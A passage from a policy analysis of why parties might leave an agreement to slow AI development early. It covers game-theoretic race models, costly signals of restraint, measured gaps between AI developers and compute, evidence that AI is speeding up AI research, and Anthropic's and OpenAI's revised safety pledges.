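The doubt about leaders' beliefs is weaker than it used to be, at least in the United States. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump saying in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins. He expects a large advantage from winning, though not necessarily a permanent military lead. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Such doubt makes an attack less likely, but it also gives a government less reason to join an agreement to slow down.

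Both camps accept that a leader might attack if convinced that a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage and that force would prevent it without unacceptable consequences. They disagree about how often all these conditions would hold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage would be fairly easy, while Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would do enough.

Much of this disagreement doesn't matter for early exit, because leaving an agreement requires fewer of these beliefs.

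| What a leader would have to believe | Preventive attack | Early exit |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's lead will be very large and lasting | Usually | No, a lead that does real harm is enough |
| Acting will stop the rival | Yes, or at least delay it a long time | No, it only has to help the leaver keep up |
| The rival will not answer with a major war | Yes, unless waiting looks even worse | The question hardly arises |
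| There is still time to return to full speed | No | Yes |

An effective threat of sabotage could therefore keep an agreement together. If restrained parties could stop a holdout at the last moment, they could risk staying longer, just as a short restart lag lets a party wait. If sabotage would not work, they would have to rely on their own development, and early exit would look better. Burdette and Demelash's reassuring conclusion about war therefore gives no reason to expect agreements to last. Patell and Guest note that governments afraid of falling behind might develop AI more recklessly instead of attacking.

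A party could also leave an agreement because it mistakenly believes that the holdout is racing to get ahead. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that China may start trying if Americans keep describing the situation as a race.

### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that could each be the first to deploy AGI. The first one pays a cost I. With probability π (pi) the system works as intended and produces a prize worth V, of which the other state gets a share S. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each state D, whichever of them built it. The expected payoffs are

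first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Tan assumes that S is close to zero, because the first state to have AGI would dominate every field.

Suppose the cost is 10, the prize is 25, and there is an 80 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. Going first is worth 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, and coming second is worth −20. Both states would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get 0. But a state that expects its rival to deploy would rather lose 10 than 20, so it tries to go first.

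Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region," which runs from 12.5 to 37.5 in this example. Below 12.5, the prize for beating the rival is too small to justify deploying, and above 37.5 a state would deploy even if it had no rival. The loss from a catastrophe does not affect the lower limit, because it is the same in both of the payoffs a state compares.

| | Catastrophe costs each state 100 | Catastrophe costs each state 500 |
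|---|---|---|
| Prize above which a state would rather go first than second | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Prize above which it would deploy without a rival | 37.5 | 137.5 |
| Prize above which deployment benefits the two states together | 62.5 | 262.5 |

A worse catastrophe makes the region larger but does not make either state more careful. Tan infers that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, but might if it led governments to change the payoffs.

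This result depends on Tan's assumption that the rival will accelerate regardless, so a state that holds back comes second. If holding back kept both states safe, the lower limit would be 37.5 and would rise with the severity of a catastrophe. Tan's example of this is nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect the peace to continue. The model therefore explains why a state would race once it is sure that its rival will deploy, but not why it would be sure of that.

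The catastrophe also cancels out only if both states' systems are equally safe. Suppose one state thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of working safely and its rival's only 70 percent. Letting the rival go first would add 10 to the first state's expected loss, and the lower limit would fall from 12.5 to zero. Tan calls this the saviour's trap, because the state most worried about a catastrophe may be in the greatest hurry. By the same formula, a state that thinks its rival is more careful has a reason to hold back.

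The model uses continuous time, but timing plays a smaller part in it than this suggests. More research time makes AGI safer and the prize changes over time, but the limits come from a single comparison at the moment of deployment. Tan leaves the question of how much a party gains by waiting a little longer to later work. The model therefore cannot be used to decide whether a restrained party should leave this year or next, which was the main question in the earlier examples with yearly losses.

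In Tan's account, waiting can be stable if reliable monitoring shows that the rival is still far from being able to deploy, since the leader can then take its time over safety. But a state that saw through the same monitoring that its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Good information about a state outside an agreement could likewise keep the agreement together for years and then make it collapse suddenly.

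One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the example with a catastrophe cost of 100, guaranteeing the second state 40 percent of the prize would raise the lower limit to 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two states jointly. But the winner would have to hand over that share after becoming dominant, and the commitment problem is that the other state couldn't rely on a promise to do so.

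The other remedy avoids part of this difficulty by requiring the developer to deposit money before deployment, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. To remove the suicide region entirely, the deposit would have to be 200, twice the loss one state would suffer in a catastrophe. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the losses from global ruin, but a smaller sum would still make a state somewhat more cautious. Someone would also have to be able to demand a deposit from both rivals.

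In the model, whether a restrained party has reason to leave depends on how long it would take to restart. If it could still overtake the holdout, Tan's reasoning favors leaving in time to do so. If it is sure to finish second, leaving only adds to its expenses, because second place is worth the same however hard it tried. The pressure to leave would therefore build while the party could still win and fall once it no longer could. In reality, second place is probably worth more to a state that is close behind, so some pressure would remain.

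### When a shared danger helps cooperation

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also models the race as a game between two players, the United States and China. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries choose once. Both would gain by cooperating, which would bring the most economic growth, but each does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other.

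Later versions of Root's model add powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play has this effect even though it often helps players cooperate. A longer future similarly led to more fighting in Tingley's experiment. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, its spread to other actors, and systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

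That seems to contradict Tan, whose players ignore the shared danger. A small game with made-up payoffs shows how both results can be right. In this game, each country loses 2 from the shared danger unless both cooperate.

| What the two countries do | One country's payoff without the shared danger | With the shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| It sabotages, the other cooperates | 4 | 2 |
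| It cooperates, the other sabotages | 0 | −2 |
| Both sabotage | 1 | −1 |

Sabotage is always the better choice unless the countries share the danger. If they do, each does better by matching the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage can both last. A shared danger encourages restraint if restraint on both sides would remove it. In Tan's model, the danger does not encourage restraint, because a state that holds back expects its rival to deploy anyway.

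Tan draws a similar contrast with an earlier RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from AI with the wrong goals outweighs the advantage of being first. Its players choose before the race begins, whereas Tan's are already racing. Waiting may therefore be stable if states agree to it early, but much less so if they negotiate when one is about to finish.

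Neither Tan nor Root models an agreement with members and an outsider. If the outsider would never cooperate, the members' position is like that of Tan's players. If it might join after seeing enough others hold back, staying in the agreement could help bring it in, and leaving early would end that chance. The players in Root's games also sabotage each other, unlike a party that only leaves an agreement. The models are more useful for judging whether rivals could reach an agreement than for predicting when a member would leave one.

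### Could the leader make its promise believable?

Patell and Guest reply to the pessimists that a leader might be able to reassure its rivals. They ask how the United States could convince others that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They call this restraint, meaning limits on how a state uses its power, not on how fast it develops AI.

The United States could send a costly signal, which means accepting a cost to show its intentions or give itself a reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest use Quek's four types of costly signal.

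| Type of signal | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that damages its reputation if it is broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some of the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets that a third party holds and later returns |

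Most of these signals were developed to show that a state is willing to fight. Showing that it will not exploit its strength is harder. Suppose rivals will start a war that would leave the leader 30 worse off unless it reassures them. A peaceful leader would accept a loss of up to 30 to avoid the war. A leader that secretly expects to gain 100 by dominating its rivals would accept a loss of up to 130. The aggressive leader will therefore accept any sunk cost that the peaceful one would, so rivals cannot use it to tell them apart. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

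Tying hands can work in this example only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country benefited, and foreign governments could do little to a state that no longer needed them.

Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty large enough to hold a state to an agreement today may be too small once that state is far stronger. Forfeiting a deposit of hundreds of billions of dollars would be a huge loss now, but it might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger.

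Intentions can also change, which they call the type shift problem. Even if rivals correctly believe that today's officials are peaceful, voters may replace those officials, or the same officials may become more ambitious when domination becomes possible. Regular diplomacy helps a little because it gives rivals fresh evidence of what the current government wants, though not of what a future government will want.

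Holding assets in escrow, with an independent third party, avoids relying on reputation. The leader could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its promise. The chips would not have to be returned by a set date, so the leader could not wait to get them back and then attack. But the leader might be strong enough to take them by force. Patell and Guest regard such ideas as speculative and far outside current American policy.

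They point to the restoration of United Nations sanctions under the Iran nuclear deal as a partial precedent for automatic punishment. Once a member reported a serious breach, the sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. The example is encouraging about whether states can set up such a procedure, but less encouraging about whether it would work against a powerful rival, because Iran was much weaker than the countries punishing it.

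### Removing the option to attack

A leading country could also make it impossible, or at least much harder, for itself to attack. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. For example, it could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate others, or that refuse to help do so even when their own government asks. It could also build weapons that work only in defense. A weapon that switches itself off outside a permitted area is easier to design than one that has to judge who started a war.

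In principle, this would solve both problems, because a state that could not attack would stay harmless however strong it became and whoever governed it. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and a government with full access to a model could cheaply undo its training. Even an AI system that never helped design a weapon might make scientific discoveries with military uses, or help build a successor without the same limits.

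Rivals would also need proof that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed. Coe and Vaynman's work on inspections suggests that a developer that showed its rivals enough to reassure them might also help them catch up.

Patell and Guest think reassurance would be very difficult if rivals were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and use it against them. Real governments are less sure. Suppose a rival sees an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that the United States would gain it if it is, and an 80 percent chance that the United States would then threaten the rival's survival. The overall risk is 20 percent. If the rival would lose 200 in that case, its expected loss is 40, and a war that removed the danger at a loss of 30 would look worthwhile. If better signals reduced the 80 percent to 50 percent, the expected loss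 would fall to 25, and the rival would do better to wait.

Partial reassurance can also be enough if the leader's advantage is temporary, because its promise then has to last only until others catch up.

### What reassurance would do for an agreement

In an agreement to slow AI development, the holdout has to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest write about the United States and leave it to others to adapt their ideas to other countries. Sunk costs would raise the same problem here, because a holdout that planned to exploit its lead would gain the most from keeping its rivals slow and would have good reason to imitate a peaceful holdout.

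Reassurance that prevents an attack might not prevent an exit. Suppose the worried state in the last example is a restrained party that would lose only 5 by leaving its agreement. With an expected loss of 25, it should leave if leaving would prevent more than a fifth of that loss. If leaving would prevent only a tenth, it should stay, even if the expected loss were still 40. Whether a party should exit early therefore depends on how much its own faster progress would protect it, as well as how far it trusts the holdout.

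What the promise covers also matters. A holdout might credibly promise not to threaten anyone's survival but still use its lead to take customers or demand better terms in negotiations. That risk could be enough to make a state or company leave the agreement.

Some researchers prefer to reduce the harm that a rival's lead could do. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become better able to withstand an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Parties to an agreement restraining AI development could do the same if it exempted defensive work, and they could then tolerate a larger lead by a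 holdout before leaving the agreement. The exemption would need careful limits, because research on defending against advanced AI may also make a party's own AI more capable.

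## Measurements of AI leads and how fast they change

Predicting an early exit from an agreement on AI requires knowing how much a holdout would gain, how quickly, and whether the restrained parties could later reverse that gain. Researchers have fairly good data on how far one group of AI models trails another on tests, but weaker data on how fast the gap is changing. Nobody has a way to convert a gap in test scores into a change in the odds of winning a conflict, which is what the bargaining models use.

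### How far behind the followers are

Individual tests soon stop distinguishing between the best AI models, because those models answer almost every question correctly. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural zero, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. By Epoch's count, the best score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch reported that a new OpenAI model had roughly tied it, so leads among the top American companies can still disappear very fast.

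The most useful public comparison for holdouts is with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and according to Epoch AI they have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026.

Those two figures do not match the long-run trend, because at 14 points a year a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. The most likely explanation is that the leaders have recently improved much faster than their two-year average, which makes the same gap in points a shorter lead in months. The time since the leaders passed a follower's current score can also differ from the time the follower needs to reach the leaders' current score. If the follower improves more slowly, the first may be four months and the second seven. A restrained party that stops improving needs to know the second figure.

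Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind at its release on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. A lag measured on launch day therefore makes open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

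Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Closed models could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could, which put open models 4.4 months behind. But the task length for open models was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months without any developer deliberately slowing down. This forecast is sensitive to the growth rates. If the task length for closed models doubled every 4.5 months instead, catching up would take almost two years.

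Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 tests, found a larger gap on tests whose questions are not public. The gap between American and Chinese companies is also larger in broader judgments. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, Dan Wang puts it at six to nine months.

| Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|
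| Open-weight models, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3, 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, on the same day (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Open-weight models, by length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Open-weight models on public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models on private tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8–10 months |
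| Chinese companies compared with American ones (Hoover Institution) | 6–9 months |

Raschka warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. The true lead could therefore be longer than the public one, or shorter if a holdout has a better model than those it has published.

### Computing power

Countries also differ in compute, the computing power they get from AI chips. Compute determines how many experiments researchers can run and how many copies of a finished model can work at once. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77 percent of the world's AI compute and China 12 percent, a ratio of just over six to one. Wang's figure is about seven to one, and a Forethought analysis from October 2026 uses nine to one.

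A ratio of that size is compatible with a lead of only a few months because, as RAND explains, even American companies use just a fraction of their compute to train their best models. A country with much less compute can still train a strong model, but it has more trouble running that model for millions of users and trying many research ideas at once.

The ratio is uncertain partly because China has many chips that US export restrictions were meant to keep out. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Chinese companies also rent chips in nearby countries. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved simultaneously against chip smuggling, chip renting and the copying of American models' outputs.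 *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind as a result.

This would make restraint safer for American companies, but it depends on policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes Washington as choosing between strict enforcement and a more transactional approach to China, with something in between most likely. A party that relies on a compute lead while restraining itself therefore also needs future governments to protect that lead.

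### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI is speeding up AI research, a lead that takes a year to close today might take much less time to close later. The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

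Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was close to 1.3 or 3.

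A speed-up in capability scores does not prove that AI caused it. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four capability measures, but it seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, rather than from AI doing research. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration but thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

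METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Another METR researcher, Kwa, has argued that work other than coding may limit the speed-up, though some colleagues disagree. If half of a research team's time goes to such work and AI cannot help with it, even instant coding can only double the team's output. Both arguments are compatible with today's estimated speed-up of about two, but they lead to very different forecasts for next year.

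In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment in the organization. But in an interview reported by The News International on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

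The two Google statements can both be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI may do a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. Anthropic may also be further along than Google, or the two companies' indexes may count different things. Outsiders cannot tell which explanations are right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying publishing it could help other developers go faster.

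Outsiders would know less about a holdout than METR knew about Anthropic. METR had the company's cooperation, interviews and private data, and its estimate still ranged from 1.3 to 3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judges it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but it published this almost four months later, which is as long as the average lead in Epoch's data.

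### Can the United States afford to slow down?

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) assumes that pacing frontier AI development is good for safety. The paper asks whether doing so, while companies continue to deploy AI, would put the United States at a disadvantage against China. Parrack concludes that any disadvantage looks tolerable, because the country's real advantage is its compute rather than its few months' lead in research.

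Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's compute, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Assuming that both labs have equally good AI, Parrack suggests that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. This is close to a square-root rule, under which a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

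The American lab could then match the Chinese lab's speed with 1/3.5, or 29 percent, of its own compute. This does not depend on the square-root rule, since two equally skilled labs with the same compute and the same AI should be about equally fast. If the American lab instead used twice as much compute as the Chinese lab, or 57 percent of its own, then by the square-root rule it would do research about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43 percent left for safety and security.

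If the United States has 9 units of compute to China's 1, and China uses half of its unit for research, the United States can match that research and have 8.5 units left for deployment, compared with China's 0.5. The United States can then run 17 times as much AI in its economy and armed forces as China can.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when American companies cannot. If China put its 0.5 units into one project and four separate American labs each matched it, the labs would use 2 units together. The United States would have 7 left, or 14 times as much as China. Pooling therefore does little to weaken the deployment argument. It could weaken the research argument more, because an American lab would need almost 6 percent of all American AI compute to keep up on its own, and the 3.5-fold edge over a typical Chinese lab would no longer apply.

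The speed advantage does not show up clearly in the measured gaps. If the leaders did research 1.9 times as fast for a year and nobody copied anything, their lead would grow by almost six months, measured at the leaders' pace. But Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag has grown only from three months in an earlier analysis to four. Open-weight models are an imperfect stand-in for Chinese companies, and the difference in compute may have been smaller in the past. Still, the followers have probably been getting much of their progress from the leaders.

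One way followers can catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Parrack accepts that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal its way to the frontier. But copying also makes it less dangerous for the leaders to slow down, because a follower that depends on them slows down too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for domestic regulation. It is unclear how much copying matters. According to the newsletter essay *America First*, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 certainly borrowed something from American models, but Chinese labs also developed important techniques of their own. The essay offers only a rough guess at how the credit divides.

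Theft is more dangerous because it can wipe out a lead overnight. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) points out that a cybersecurity startup broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts, and argues that a government could do much more. A country that stole a model that could do research by itself would gain the leaders' best researcher as well as their lead. That risk is a reason to improve security whether or not anyone slows down. Parrack wants pacing partly because it would give companies time to improve their defenses. However, theft doesn't change the difference in compute, so a thief with a ninth of the chips could still run far fewer copies of the model.

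The objection most relevant to early exit is that a lost lead might be permanent. Chris Brose, president of the defense technology company Anduril, raises it in a podcast interview quoted in *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026). He reasons that better AI helps to build still better AI. Brose has an interest in a fast race because Anduril sells AI weapons, but his reasoning deserves an answer.

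According to Parrack's figures, a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research 1.9 times as fast. METR estimates that Anthropic's research speed roughly doubled in about a year, mostly because of AI. If a holdout had that kind of AI and a restrained lab did not, the holdout's gain in speed would roughly cancel out a 3.5-fold compute advantage for the restrained lab. The American lead in compute could therefore make up for falling somewhat behind, but perhaps not for falling a full year behind while AI is speeding up research.

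The nine-to-one ratio also describes the country as a whole, so a company that slowed down alone could still fall behind its American competitors.

### How long a lead would last

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15 percent of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year. That is longer than any lag in the table above. Whether the holdout would catch up during a year of pacing depends on how fast it grew and how much progress the restrained parties still made.

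The calculation below is an illustration and not a forecast. It starts with Epoch's average gap of 8 points. The holdout gains either 14 points a year, which is the leaders' long-run pace, or 28, as if AI had sped up its research about as much as METR estimates for Anthropic. The time until it catches up is

months = 12 × gap ÷ (holdout's yearly gain − restrained party's yearly gain).

| Restrained party's progress | Holdout gains 14 points a year | Holdout gains 28 points a year |
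|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 3.4 months |
| Half as fast as the holdout | 13.7 months | 6.9 months |
| Three-quarters as fast as the holdout | 27.4 months | 13.7 months |

These times are shorter if a party needs time to restart. A party that had stopped completely and needed three months to return to full speed would have to leave the agreement after about four months in the slower case and after less than two weeks in the faster one. Slowing down is much safer than stopping. A leader capable of gaining 28 points a year could halve its speed and keep its whole lead over a holdout that gains 14, which is another form of Parrack's argument.

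The most important uncertainty is how fast the holdout would grow once the leaders had slowed down. If half of a 14-point annual gain came from copying the leaders, and that half disappeared, the holdout would gain only 7 points a year and need almost 14 months to catch up with a party that had stopped. At 28 points a year, it would need less than three and a half months. This fourfold range is wider than the range of estimates for the present gap, which runs from about three months to ten. More tests of today's models can narrow the estimate of the gap, but they provide little evidence of how fast a holdout would grow without leaders to copy, because the leaders have not yet slowed down long enough to measure it.

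## What AI developers and governments have done under competitive pressure

The leading AI developers have not yet slowed down together, because nothing obliges them to. As of early December 2026, no binding agreement between countries or between companies limited frontier AI development. Because there was no such agreement to leave, what companies and governments have done gives only indirect evidence on early exit.

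Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 was an obvious opportunity for such an agreement. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks possible. The visit produced even less than that. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, reports that Trump's team announced an AI dialogue and a hotline beforehand, and that the meeting itself added no details. The hotline may be only an arrangement for the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier to answer their phones in a crisis.

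California, New York and the European Union have begun to legally require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But a company can comply without slowing its AI development, as it can with the White House Accord.

A government that leaves an agreement early accepted restraint, then gave it up because of what it expected a rival to become. A government that refuses to join may give the same reason, but it may never have wanted restraint on any terms. In AI, the closest parallel to early exit is a company dropping a pledge, because the company gives up a limit it had set for itself.

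### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules that tied the safeguards it would need to the abilities of its models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The promise also covered releasing models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It applied whether or not competitors did the same.

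Anthropic replaced this promise on February 24, 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new version separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked "likely enough" that it wanted to prepare.

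On that account, Anthropic was responding to a situation it expected rather than one that already existed, which makes this the closest known case of early exit in AI. The match is imperfect because Anthropic described a future in which it would be the only company to stop, not a particular rival about to overtake it.

Its other explanations had less to do with rivals. In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

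- The thresholds were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible."

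Even a company without competitors would want to rewrite a promise to stop development until it met an impossible standard. But executives also cited competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. These remarks describe how fast rivals were already moving, so Anthropic was responding partly to existing competition, although no pause had yet left it behind.

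Anthropic's timing is harder to explain. A company that has not paused has no restart lag, so by the logic of the earlier examples it has no reason to leave before the pledge constrains it. Anthropic also said it had met its existing safeguards at reasonable cost, so it could have waited until a new model forced it to choose. One likely reason it didn't is that breaking a promise just when it applies looks worse than rewriting it beforehand. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the higher levels. Leaving can therefore look worse the longer a company waits, even when it has nothing to restart, which gives companies a motive for early exit that the fishing towns did not have.

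Anthropic rewrote its promise early but was still criticized. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such company promises worthless. Mowshowitz also describes a likely effect on others, who may ask why they should promise what Anthropic could not, much as the second restrained town in the fishing example builds boats because the first one has.

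### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic's new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Its promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which the company defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

If Anthropic has such a model or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead." If there is instead strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions and delay until it can. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will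 make a significant effort to copy it but will not necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic's promise to delay while leading allows an early exit. The obligation ends once the company stops believing that its lead is significant, even if no rival has overtaken it. It also begins only if there is clear evidence about what competitors will soon build. Anthropic cannot see inside its competitors' laboratories, so uncertainty alone could prevent the promise from applying. Recent leads have also been short, which would make it hard for a leading company to show that no competitor was close. In November, OpenAI roughly tied Anthropic's record-setting model within eight days.

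Commercial motives explain the February decision about as well as fear of careless rivals does, since a pause would have lost Anthropic customers whether or not it made the world less safe. If competitors became careful, a company worried mainly about careless rivals would accept delays, as Anthropic has promised to do, while one worried mainly about revenue would try to avoid them. Anthropic has not yet had to keep its promise, because nobody has shown that all the relevant competitors are careful.

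In notes on version 3.1, published in April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. But because it gave up its obligation to pause, others can no longer rely on it to do so.

On November 18, 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company." According to The Next Web, the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the February decision. Anthropic argues in its policy that a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier than by stopping alone. That may be true of one company's choice considered in isolation, but every competitor can make the same argument, and Anthropic's speed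 helps persuade them of it.

### OpenAI's clause for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version published in April 2025, sets out the safeguards a model needs once its abilities reach a level called High, and stricter ones for a level called Critical. OpenAI says it could adjust its requirements in the relevant area if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

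| Promise | What decides whether it applies | What the company must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's original promise, until February 2026 | Its own models outrun its safeguards | Must pause, whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead | Its belief about its lead and what rivals will soon build | Must delay, but only while it believes its lead is significant |
| Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals | Strong evidence that all relevant rivals have contained the risk | Must delay until it matches them |
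| OpenAI's clause on careless rivals | A rival's confirmed action | May lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level |

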